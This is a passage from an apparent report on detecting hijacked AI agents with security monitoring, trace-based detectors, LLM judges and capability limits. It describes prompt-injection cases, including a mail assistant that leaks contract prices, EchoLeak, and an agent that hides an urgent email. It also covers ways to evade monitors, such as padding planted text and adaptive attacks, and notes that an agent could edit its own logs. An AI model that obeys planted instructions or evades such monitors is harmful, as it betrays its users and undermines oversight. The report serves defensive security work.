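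KRONE raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 83% for earlier methods to 93% on three public benchmarks and logs from ByteDance's cloud. Much of the gain came from its nested structure, which raised F1 from 42% to 88% when added to a simple detector.

Sequence models work well on ordinary software because a program follows fixed code and can write only a limited set of log entries. An AI agent may take a different route to the same result each time, so it produces many more unfamiliar but harmless sequences. A hijacked agent can also follow a familiar sequence, as the mail assistant did when it stole contract prices. That theft differed from normal activity in the content of the messages and the recipient, and researchers have since built detectors that check agent traces for such evidence.

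### Joining weak signals into one case

A SOC rarely depends on one score. Its software attaches an account, a machine and a time to each alert, and EDR software also records which program started which. Analysts and correlation rules use these details to group alerts that mean little on their own into one case.

| Shared detail | What it connects | How it can mislead with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
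| Account | Actions by one identity on different systems | An agent may use its owner's account, which mixes the two sets of actions. |
| Machine | Alerts from different tools on one computer | A developer's laptop runs many unrelated jobs. |
| Process tree | A program and everything it started | A cloud-based agent may start nothing on the laptop. |
| Time | Steps that follow each other closely | An attacker can wait. In the Cline attack, the rogue release came 20 days after the hijacking. |

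In 2026, Elastic, a security software company, published an investigation of this kind into a developer's macOS computer on which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was in regular use. Elastic's analysts reached the computer by two routes, one starting from a web domain with a poor reputation and the other from a group of related endpoint alerts.

The alerts went back several days. On 20 July, Elastic's software flagged programs used for private networks and tunnels, which can make a service on a laptop reachable from the internet. The next day, a Python script contacted an outside analytics address. On 22 July, alerts about AI agents starting other programs jumped, though most alerts of this kind are harmless.

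On 23 July, a command shell started by Claude Code sent a username and password to a web address run by a free tunnel service, then fetched spending figures. The same session opened a second tunnel to a service on the laptop and installed LaunchAgents, which make macOS start programs automatically, to keep the tunnels running. Some sessions that day ran with a setting that skips the agent's permission requests.

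No single Elastic rule covered the whole sequence. The analysts rebuilt it as one case by following the process tree and the timestamps. It looked serious because stolen credentials, tunnels and programs that survive a restart are all common in real intrusions. The script also contained some Russian text, which could tempt an analyst to guess at an attacker's nationality.

Elastic did not show that an attacker was involved. It leaves open the possibility that a developer asked the agent to put a private dashboard online, log in to test it and keep it running, which would also fit the records. It advises analysts not to close such alerts merely because a trusted coding agent started the programs, and not to call every tunnel an intrusion.

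The case is good evidence that analysts can reconstruct what an agent did from endpoint records. Those records do not show why the agent did it, so the case is not evidence that analysts can use them to identify a hijacking. To find the reason, an analyst could ask the developer or check the agent trace for the request or outside text that led to the tunnel.

It also shows a problem with adding up weak signals. Suppose each of three alerts fires in 1% of harmless sessions. If they were independent, all three would fire together in one harmless session in a million. But opening a tunnel, logging in through it and keeping it running are parts of one job, so a developer putting a dashboard online may set off all three. Correlating alerts gives an analyst a fuller account of events, but the number of alerts in a case can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

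### Unusual is not the same as malicious

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, makes the best-known argument against relying on anomaly detection. Sommer and Paxson wanted to explain why companies used so few of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers had produced. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity, and normal network traffic varies enormously.

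Mistakes in anomaly detection also do more harm than mistakes in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Even when an anomaly score is correct, the analyst still has to work out what the activity means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that isolation forests are effective at finding geometrically isolated points, meaning those far from the rest of the data. The proof does not show that attacks will be among those points, because that depends on the attacks and on the features the SOC has chosen.

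Ghifiardi and Rachman's results support Sommer and Paxson, although the paper itself is more optimistic. The isolation forest and the autoencoder each had an AUC of a little over 0.7. But one of their seven inputs was the category that the SIEM had already given the alert, and that input alone had an AUC of 0.995. Without it, both methods fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate harmless alerts as more unusual than real threats. The detectors added nothing to the SIEM's category and separated threats from harmless alerts less well than the category did alone.

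Ghifiardi and Rachman then applied the trained models to alerts from a government health agency. Both models did slightly worse than chance. The agency used a different SIEM, and some inputs had only rough equivalents there, so the test is better evidence about moving a model between organisations than about retraining one for each.

Ghantasala and colleagues tested their framework on genuine attack activity in the Los Alamos records, where a red team hired to imitate attackers had broken into accounts. Each case was one user's activity on one day, and 60 of the 13,102 cases involved the red team. The detector raised about ten alerts a day. Fewer than 5% of the alerts were real, and the detector caught only seven of the 60 red-team cases. Simply ranking users by the number of new machines they logged in to gave a slightly better AUC (0.76) than the detector (0.73).

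That test did not cover some of the framework's intended strengths because the records lacked job roles and a business calendar. Still, the developers have applied for a patent on the method, so they had a strong reason to want a better result. The share of false alerts also depends on how rare attacks are, as a later section explains.

Practitioners usually respond by narrowing the detector's task, as Sommer and Paxson recommended. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the rogue Cline release within 14 minutes because it checked whether a package had come from its usual publishing pipeline. Most packages keep the same pipeline, and a change has an obvious security meaning. Whether an AI agent is behaving normally is a much broader question.

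Ghantasala and colleagues also add context by filtering out known business activity, such as a planned migration or a finance team's quarter-end work. An analyst who knows that an invoicing agent runs a large batch on the last day of the month can ignore its 95 calls. An attacker who acts on the same day could benefit from the same exception, so it should cover only the expected accounts and actions, not the whole day.

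Feedback from analysts is a third remedy. In DeepLog, a user can report a false alarm, and the model adjusts to treat similar sequences as normal. Ghantasala and colleagues have experts write rules that sort anomalies into named attack types. A second model uses those labels, and the alerts that analysts dismissed, to learn which types to expect.

Feedback helps most with recurring false alarms. It does little for missed attacks, because an analyst cannot correct an alert that never appeared. It can also train a model to dismiss real attacks. In the Los Alamos test, the second model labelled six of the seven red-team cases that the detector had caught as expected activity. A SOC that let this model close alerts would have discarded those six. The model had learned from synthetic attacks and a stand-in for dismissed alerts, so real feedback might have produced better results.

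### Retraining, drift and thresholds between shifts

Normal activity changes as people change jobs and companies install new software. Engineers call this drift. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) that anomaly detectors are highly sensitive to drift, and that fixed rules also raise more false alarms as the organisation changes. AI agents may drift more abruptly than people. If a developer changes an agent's model or adds a tool in the evening, the night shift may see every copy of the agent start behaving differently at once.

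Ghantasala and colleagues recompute baselines on a schedule, for example daily, and retrain the isolation forest less often, for example weekly. A marked change in the distribution of scores prompts a check of the threshold and of whether something in the organisation has changed. New accounts have too little history for a reliable baseline, so the framework blends their own records with those of their group:

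$$\mathbf{b}_{\text{blend}}=w\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{own}}+(1-w)\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{group}}, \qquad w=\frac{m}{m+\kappa}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the account's own baseline, $m$ is the number of events recorded for the account, and $\kappa$ is a constant the SOC chooses. If $\kappa$ is 100, an account with 300 events gets three-quarters of its baseline from its own history. The framework also ignores novelty until an account has a minimum history, because almost everything a new employee does is new. A newly deployed agent would therefore have weaker monitoring in its first days, when its permissions may also be least tested.

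Retraining can make an attack part of the baseline. To prevent this, the framework keeps flagged events out of the baseline until someone has judged them. But this protects only against attacks the detector notices. If a hijacked assistant's first email to an attacker raises no alert, the address enters the account's history, and the detector no longer treats it as a new recipient when the assistant sends a second email.

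The SOC must also decide how high a score must be to raise an alert. Ghantasala and colleagues base this threshold on the number of alerts the team can review. If the system scores $N$ events a day and the team can review $k$ alerts, they set the threshold at the $1-k/N$ quantile of recent scores. With 200,000 events and 40 alerts, only the top 0.02% of scores would raise an alert.

This keeps the queue manageable only while new scores resemble recent ones. Ghantasala and colleagues set a target of ten alerts a day, and the versions of the detector they tried produced between six and sixteen. A manageable queue may also leave out most attacks. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes an isolation forest that filters events on a security platform. On past data, flagging the top 2.5% of events captured 40% of the malicious ones, and capturing all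 of them required flagging 20%.

In the Wells Fargo design, developers and data scientists calibrate the models, while security experts write and revise the rules. In many companies these people work office hours. The night shift then uses an alert threshold based on the whole day's review capacity, though it may have only one analyst. Raising the threshold at night would shorten the queue but make attacks easier when the fewest people are watching. It is safer to keep the threshold and rank the alerts, so that the analyst starts with the most serious and the day shift reviews the rest.

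A night analyst may also want to silence a rule that keeps firing. An exception that covers one agent and one action and expires in the morning does limited harm, but a permanent one may still be in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. If an outside company covers the night, its analysts may not know that a developer changed an agent that evening, so the handover notes need to include changes to agents as well as open alerts.

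## The case for watching what the agent does

General anomaly detectors are poor at separating attacks from unusual work, partly because they have no record of what the user was trying to do. With an AI agent, the user's written request provides that record, and the scaffolding can log every tool call that follows. Supporters of behavioural monitoring therefore think a SOC can ask whether an agent's actions serve the user's task, rather than the broader question of whether they are unusual.

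### The argument from actions

Attackers can reword planted instructions endlessly, but text alone does not move money or copy files. Abbasi and colleagues write that a hijacked agent "has to act through its tools". For example, an attacker who wants contract prices must get the agent to find them and send them somewhere.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe the pattern they expect in a successful attack. The agent starts on its user's task, a tool returns the planted text, and some of the agent's later actions serve the attacker. If the agent ignores the text, its later actions keep serving the user. A detector that looks only for planted text would flag both sessions, although only the hijacked one needs containment.

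Abbasi and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They took 4,987 recorded AgentDojo sessions in which an attack had failed and counted how many each detector flagged. A simple text classifier flagged 31%. AlignmentCheck, a tool from Meta that uses a language model to judge an agent's actions, flagged 21% when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B and 6% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With either model, it still caught about nine in ten of the successful attacks. Its advantage over the classifier was only just distinguishable from chance with Llama but large with Claude.

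Looking for planted text is also hard because ordinary messages are full of instructions. An email asking staff to bring a laptop to a workshop contains an instruction that has nothing to do with what the assistant's user wants. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) right after an agent had read a tool's output. In applications they were trained on, standard probes flagged the attacks, but also a median of 98% of harmless look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. Better training examples removed many of these false alarms, but the improved probes missed more attacks in new applications.

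Text filters can work before the agent acts, so many supporters of behavioural monitoring want both. They object to relying on filters alone. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, points out that most guardrail models are trained on an agent system's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between.

University researchers and companies that build or protect agents support the argument. Staff at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, helped develop one of the detectors described below. Meta releases AlignmentCheck as open-source software and uses the suite that contains it. Gray Swan, StepSecurity and Elastic sell products that monitor agents or the computers they run on, so they benefit when customers accept the argument.

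Agents act through their answers as well as through tools. In EchoLeak, the data left through a web address in Copilot's answer, so a log of tool calls would have contained a search of the victim's files but no outgoing message. An assistant can also harm its user by leaving an urgent email out of a summary. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's answers too, but some harmful answers will look normal to anyone who has not read the same emails.

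### What the SOC has to log

Behavioural monitoring depends on records that many companies do not yet collect in one place. For the hijacked mail assistant, and for agents that can run programs, a SOC would need the following.

| Record | What it adds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The manager asked only for a summary of the morning's email. | An analyst has nothing to compare the search for contracts with. |
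| Tool names, in order | The assistant read messages, searched and then sent an email. | Separate logs have to be matched by time. |
| Arguments | The search terms, the recipient and the text of the email. | A theft looks the same as a routine reply. |
| Results | The stranger's message with the planted text. | Nobody can find the source or check which other agents read it. |
| The agent's own identity | The assistant sent the email, and the manager did not. | The baseline mixes a person's work with an agent's. |
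| Programs started and connections made | What a script did after the agent ran it. | The trace contains only the script's name. |
| The final answer | A normal summary, or a link that carries data out. | Attacks like EchoLeak leave no outgoing step. |

The entry on programs matters most for coding agents. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that records what an agent executes. Its developers tested it on 202 combinations of a harmless task and a malicious "skill", a package of instructions that an agent loads for a type of work. In some combinations, the instructions only had the agent run an attached script. The harmful commands were inside the script, so neither a review of the instructions nor a list of tool calls would reveal them.

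AgentSpy was effective at exposing these attacks, but it missed one script that added an attacker's address to the places where the agent's project could send its code. AgentSpy raised no alert because the agent never sent anything there during the test. Developers often add such addresses for good reasons, so a SOC would need a custom rule for tasks in which an agent has no reason to add one.

Network records can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) captures the traffic from a single tool call, decrypts web requests through a local proxy where it can, and sorts everything by time. If a tool that should only convert a document also contacts an unknown server, the network record will show the contact even if the agent's own trace does not.

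The results column of an agent trace holds the full text of people's emails and files, which makes the log worth stealing. Detectors also depend on accurate records, and an agent with a command line might be able to edit a log stored on the same computer. The scaffolding or a gateway (software that passes calls between the agent and its tools) should therefore write the log somewhere the agent cannot reach. When the agent runs on a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the customer gets only the records that the provider chooses to supply.

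### Learned rules of normal order

Some agents follow nearly the same procedure every time, and a detector can learn that procedure from past sessions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this using only gateway logs, which contain each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the accepted symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. To allow for this, TraceAegis gives each tool a level based on its earliest position in normal traces, then adjusts the levels until all the traces fit one hierarchy. Departments contacted in varying order end up on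 the same level. TraceAegis can then split this patient's session into two units, one leading to orthopaedics and one to psychiatry.

A language model then writes the conditions for each type of unit. For example, if past patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as grounds for that referral. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis flags it if any unit's order has not occurred before. Otherwise, a language model compares the details with the rule's conditions, and TraceAegis flags the trace if they don't match.

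The dataset covered the clinic agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an unfamiliar order. The rest had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry. About half of the test traces were abnormal. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.95 on the clinic agent and 0.94 on the purchasing agent. Without the learned rules, the same model scored 0.87 and 0.65.

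The rules helped most with familiar orders. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught 130 of 150 such cases, while GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 13. But TraceAegis also raised false alarms. On the clinic agent, it had 97% recall and 93% precision. If half the test traces were abnormal, it would have flagged about 8% of the normal ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's red team planted 140 anomalies in the agent's sequence of steps, and TraceAegis found 132. In one attack, a configuration file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The paper does not give the number of false alarms in this trial.

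Learned rules can catch a skipped approval or a check done too late, even if each step looks reasonable on its own. They suit agents with a narrow job, such as Cline's triage agent. A general mail assistant has no fixed procedure, so TraceAegis would either flag much of its work or need rules so loose that they allowed almost any order of steps. Many of the test anomalies were errors or improper requests from users, so the scores don't measure how well TraceAegis catches hijackings.

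### Models that read the sequence

DriftNet is a neural network, so it can learn looser patterns than TraceAegis's rules. It learns from both normal and hijacked sessions. For each step, it combines the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into one text. A language encoder turns that text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. DriftNet adds four numbers describing any email or web addresses in the arguments, including whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation.

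A small transformer then reads all the steps together and estimates the probability that an attacker hijacked the session. It also labels each step as benign, the point where the planted text came in, hijacked, or a failed injection. From these labels, an analyst would know which email to remove, which actions to reverse, and whether the agent had resisted an attack.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions they had generated with a Llama model. They trained DriftNet on 9,081 sessions and tested it on 1,722 with different types of task. Hijacked sessions made up 45% of the test set.

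DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 hijacked sessions and raised 14 false alarms among the other 947, for an F1 score of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. It found 93% of the attacks in which the agent did some normal work before obeying the planted text, compared with 17% for a simpler classifier that counted outside addresses and suspicious words.

These results are impressive, but the artificial data probably made the task too easy. The fictional users and companies in AgentDrift often appear in only one type of session, hijacked or not. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup based on these identities alone classified 87% of sessions correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. They argue that the identities cannot explain how well DriftNet labels individual steps.

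Abbasi and colleagues found that a classifier that weighed only words and word pairs could separate attacks from benign sessions in AgentDrift almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. One of its best clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. They also tested DriftNet, whose code was not public, by building their own version from its design. When they added 1,200 characters to each piece of planted text, the share of attacks this version caught fell from 80% to 53%. They did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent, but the test shows that a detector of behaviour can still be sensitive to text that the attacker writes.

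Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, took another approach and trained a model only on normal sequences, 5,752 of them. One part of the model converts the task into a list of numbers. Another reads the steps in order, condenses them into a list of the same length and tries to reconstruct the steps from it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

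The first term is small when a task's numbers are closer to those of its own steps than to those of other tasks' steps. The second is the reconstruction error, as in an autoencoder. A sequence can therefore look wrong either because it does not fit the task or because its steps do not belong together.

The order of an agent's steps matters. Advani first averaged the steps of each sequence and fed the result to an isolation forest, which reached an F1 score of only 0.53. Averaging hides one wrong step among several normal ones. Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one set of tasks and 0.94 on another. Together, these sets contained 1,000 normal sequences and 836 altered ones, so 45.5% were anomalies.

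A language model had made the altered sequences by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as closing the music app in the middle of a request for new songs. These errors are very different from an attack in which the agent searches for contracts and then sends them out. Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous sequences from a security benchmark, but that test included no normal sequences, so it could not measure false alarms. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more.

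### Graphs of harmless workflows

In larger systems, one agent plans the work and hands parts of it to others. An attacker can split a theft between them, so that one agent collects a file, another shortens it and a third sends it, and each step looks acceptable on its own. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the whole job into a graph to try to catch this. Each point in the graph is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool used and whether the step succeeded. The links record which step came first, which agent delegated to which, and where each piece of data went.

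Skynet trains only on harmless workflows. For each one, it makes variants that should still count as normal, for example by swapping two independent steps. It also makes variants that break one rule of orderly work, such as giving a task to an agent in the wrong role or taking data from an unusual source. Two neural networks learn to place the normal variants close to the original and the broken ones far away. One network processes the content of the steps, and the other processes how they connect.

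Since harmless work comes in many forms, Skynet groups the training workflows into 150 clusters. The anomaly score of a new workflow $G$ is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

$$S(G)=\min_{1\le k\le 150}\lVert z(G)-c_k\rVert^2$$

Here $z(G)$ is the combined output of the two networks and $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. Replacing the 150 centres with a single one reduced recall by about a third.

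Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 harmless workflows and tested it on 562 more, plus anomalies from three public collections. Anomalies made up 16.5% of the smallest test set and 59% of the combined one. Skynet caught every anomaly in two of the collections, 83% in the third and 89% overall. It also flagged five of the 562 harmless workflows, or 0.89%. Because that count is so small, the true rate for similar workflows could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

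Recall was lower for indirect prompt injection than for more obvious attacks, because the resulting workflows looked much like harmless ones. This is a serious weakness in a tool for catching hijacked agents. Skynet's inputs describe roles, tools and connections, so an email to an attacker may look the same as an email to a colleague.

The test design may also make Skynet look more accurate than it is. The harmless workflows came from a text game about household chores, simulated science experiments and a simulated web shop, while most of the anomalies came from other collections with different tasks. A detector could therefore score well by flagging unfamiliar tasks. One of the collections that Skynet handled perfectly did share the household game and the web shop, but it contained agents' own mistakes and no attacks.

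### Asking whether each step serves the request

AlignmentCheck needs no training on past sessions. It prompts a language model with a few worked examples, the user's request and a record of the agent's steps so far. The model then decides whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation says that the tool analyses the whole trace and can catch planted instructions that look harmless on their own. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a free suite that also includes a text classifier called PromptGuard 2 and a checker for insecure code.

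Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an AI travel agent whose user asks for a beach holiday on a budget. The agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an outside address. PromptGuard may catch the hidden text and drop the page. If it does not, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has switched from planning the trip to summarising the chat history, and stop it before it makes the outgoing request. The example illustrates the design and is not a test result.

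*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described AlignmentCheck as "still experimental", though Meta was already using the suite in production. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in Meta's own private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The whole suite reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but part of that reduction came from PromptGuard.

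Abbasi and colleagues independently tested Meta's prompt on recorded AgentDojo sessions, of which 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were harmless, so attacks made up 85% of the set. They also tested it on AgentDrift, where half of the test sessions were hijacked and some of the harmless ones were deliberately made to resemble hijacked ones.

| Test set | Model running the check | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
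|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% |

Recall was fairly stable, but the false alarm rate varied greatly with the model and the data. Claude had a far lower rate than Llama on AgentDojo but a higher one on AgentDrift, so a company cannot assume that a stronger model will raise fewer false alarms on its own agents. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have improved the results there. A later section covers what these rates mean when attacks are rare and how trained detectors handle unfamiliar tools.

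In this test, the model saw only the tool names and arguments, not the results. This kept planted text from reaching it directly, which matters because a language model acting as a monitor can be tricked in the same way as the agent. But leaving out the results also removes useful context. If a manager tells her assistant to do what Anna's email asks, a monitor that cannot read the email cannot tell whether Anna asked for a payment. Letting the monitor read the email would also expose it to any instructions an attacker had added.

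AlignmentCheck also relies on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in AgentDrift, the AUC with Llama fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Internal tools with names like "process_2" would make monitoring harder.

AlignmentCheck's main attraction is that it can judge a new task on its first day, when there is no history for a baseline. It can also flag a familiar sequence of tools used for the wrong purpose. But it depends on a clear request. Sending out contract prices hardly fits a request to "summarise this morning's email", but it might fit "deal with my inbox", which could cover almost anything.

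### The poisoned email in two detectors

The table compares how DriftNet and AlignmentCheck would handle the hijacked mail assistant's trace, assuming that both work as designed and that the scaffolding waits for AlignmentCheck before carrying out a call.

| Step | DriftNet, reading the finished log | AlignmentCheck, before each call |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the new messages | The result contains the stranger's instructions, so the correct label is "injection point". The arguments contain no outside address. | Reading the messages serves the request, so the call goes ahead. |
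| It searches for contracts | The correct label is "hijacked". With no outside address in the arguments, DriftNet has to rely on the text and the earlier steps. | A summary of today's email does not need old contracts. The model may flag the search or accept it as background reading. |
| It emails the prices out | The recipient is not among the manager's contacts, which is one of the signs that DriftNet's extra inputs record. | Sending prices to a stranger is not part of a summary. A flag here would still stop the email. |
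| It gives the manager her summary | The step looks normal, but DriftNet judges the whole session as hijacked. | If the earlier calls went ahead, the summary itself gives no new reason for a flag. |

DriftNet would give the SOC a better account of the incident, including the message that started it, but only after the prices had leaked. AlignmentCheck could prevent the leak, but it may not be able to identify the message responsible if it does not read the results.

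Small changes to the attack would affect DriftNet and AlignmentCheck differently. If the attacker has taken over the mailbox of a supplier the manager already knows, the recipient is one of her contacts, so DriftNet loses its clearest sign of an attack. AlignmentCheck can still compare the assistant's actions with her request, which does not mention sending anything. If she had asked her assistant to answer suppliers' questions, AlignmentCheck would have much less evidence, because sending messages would be part of the task. An unknown recipient would still show up in DriftNet's inputs, but so would every genuine new supplier.

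DriftNet and AlignmentCheck would both have trouble with the version in which the assistant marks an urgent email as read and leaves it out of the summary, sending nothing to an outside address. In 11 of DriftNet's 12 misses, the hijacked actions were similarly internal, such as moving an email to a folder or freezing a bank card. Pinjari and Saint-Germain add that nine of the 12 sessions contained no readable instruction at the step labelled as the injection, so faulty data explains some of the misses. AlignmentCheck might accept marking a message as read as a normal part of processing the inbox.

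### Delay, computing and stopping a call

A detector can stop a call only if it produces its answer before the tool finishes and the scaffolding or gateway is set up to wait for that answer. Otherwise, even a fast detector can only report the call afterwards.

| Detector | Computing and delay | Earliest point at which it can help |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | A language model checks the conditions of each unit. Liu and colleagues give no delay. | After the session, as tested. A gateway could in principle check the order of calls earlier. |
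| DriftNet | Fewer than two million trained parameters, plus a text encoder. Pinjari and Saint-Germain give no delay. | After the session, as tested. They suggest that it could also score unfinished sessions. |
| Trajectory Guard | 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, 161 on an ordinary one. | Before a planned sequence runs, though the tests used complete sequences. |
| Skynet | About 5 to 100 milliseconds per step on average, and up to about 570 in 95% of cases at the slowest stage. | After a step, in time to stop the next one. |
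| AlignmentCheck | One language-model call for each step. | Before a tool call, if the scaffolding waits. |

Advani timed four language models as judges of agent sequences, and they took between 557 and 892 milliseconds each. AlignmentCheck uses a different prompt, but its delay should be roughly similar with models of that size. An agent that makes 20 tool calls would then wait 11 to 18 seconds in total. A manager would hardly notice this in an overnight job but might switch off a check that slowed every request during the day.

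The amount of text also grows quickly, since AlignmentCheck reads the earlier actions again at each step. For a session of $n$ steps, the number of steps it reads is

$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Over a 20-step task, a detector that rereads the trace after every step reads 210 steps in total, compared with 20 for a detector that reads the finished trace once. Storing the model's work on the earlier steps can reduce the computation, but long coding sessions would still take much more computation to check than short office tasks.

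A monitoring system can reduce both costs by running a small model on every session and sending only the doubtful ones to a language model, as KRONE does with ordinary logs. The pair will miss any hijacking that the small model passes, because that session never reaches the language model. Skynet would be a poor choice for the small model in a mail system because it is weak at detecting indirect prompt injection.

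A company could instead make the agent wait only before calls that send data out, spend money or run code. If two of the 20 calls do so, the wait falls to between one and two seconds, and the language model can still read the whole trace when it judges them. The company would have to list these calls carefully, because in ShadowLeak the agent sent data out by visiting a web page, which most people would class as reading.

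## The case for limiting what the agent can do instead of relying on detection

A monitor that pauses risky tool calls still has to judge each one correctly, and an attacker can keep trying. Some security specialists would rather remove the agent's dangerous abilities. If the purchasing manager's assistant cannot send anything to a stranger, planted text cannot make it do so, no matter how well the attacker words it.

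### Repeated attempts

Suppose a detector misses a share $m$ of hijackings, the agent obeys the planted text every time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past the detector is

$$P=1-(1-m)^n$$

If the detector misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a 1% miss rate, reaching the same 64% takes just over 100 attempts, and planted emails cost almost nothing to send. This is why Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks and calls 95% a failing grade in web security (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

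Agents do not obey every hijacking attempt, which helps the defender. If an agent obeys 0.5% of attempts, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition, the chance of an undetected hijacking in 20 attempts falls to about 0.5%. If it obeys 81%, as in CAISI's tests of its best new attack, the chance is 56%. An attacker who has perfected an attack beforehand is closer to the second case.

If the SOC blocks an attacker as soon as the detector flags one attempt, the attacker can succeed only by getting past the detector on the first try, so the chance of success stays at 5% even if they had planned 20 attempts. But an attacker who sends five messages before anyone responds has a 23% chance, and one who returns from a new address after each block gets another 5% chance each time. Suspending the agent would stop all further attempts, but it would also let any stranger shut the agent down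 with a crude attack. An attacker who sends one message to each of 20 companies has a 64% chance of getting at least one past a detector, unless the companies warn each other.

Real attempts are not independent. A detector will often reach the same verdict on the same message, so repeating a failed attack may gain little. But attackers can learn from their failures, and they can rehearse against free tools such as LlamaFirewall on their own computers, where no SOC would see the alerts. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study that gave attackers time to adapt to 12 published defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human contestants beat them all. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from tricking a model into breaking its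 own rules, so the rates do not apply directly to monitors of agent behaviour, but they are still a good reason to distrust recall figures from tests in which the attacker never adapts.

The UK's NCSC published a similar view in December 2025, in an article on prompt injection by David C. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He doubts that a complete fix will come, so he advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent has, and to constrain the agent with fixed safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not suit the job.

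He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger is not allowed to search the purchasing manager's contracts, so the manager's assistant should not be able to search them after reading the stranger's email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise proposes designing agents so that untrusted input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper accepts that such an agent cannot do arbitrary tasks, and considers general-purpose agents built on current language models unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

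### Willison's three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, instructions planted in the untrusted content can lead it to send private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click, and EchoLeak used an image. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the specific route the data took. They cannot do this for customers who assemble their own agents from different suppliers' tools, each of which may add one of the three conditions. A single tool can also add all three. One GitHub connector let an agent read public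 issues, access private code and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that do damage without stealing data. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

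An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. It has A and B, so it must ask before it books or pays, and it may visit only addresses that come from trusted sources. A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems has B and C, so its developers filter out material by unknown authors. An agent may also change which of these it has during a session. It could research a topic on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

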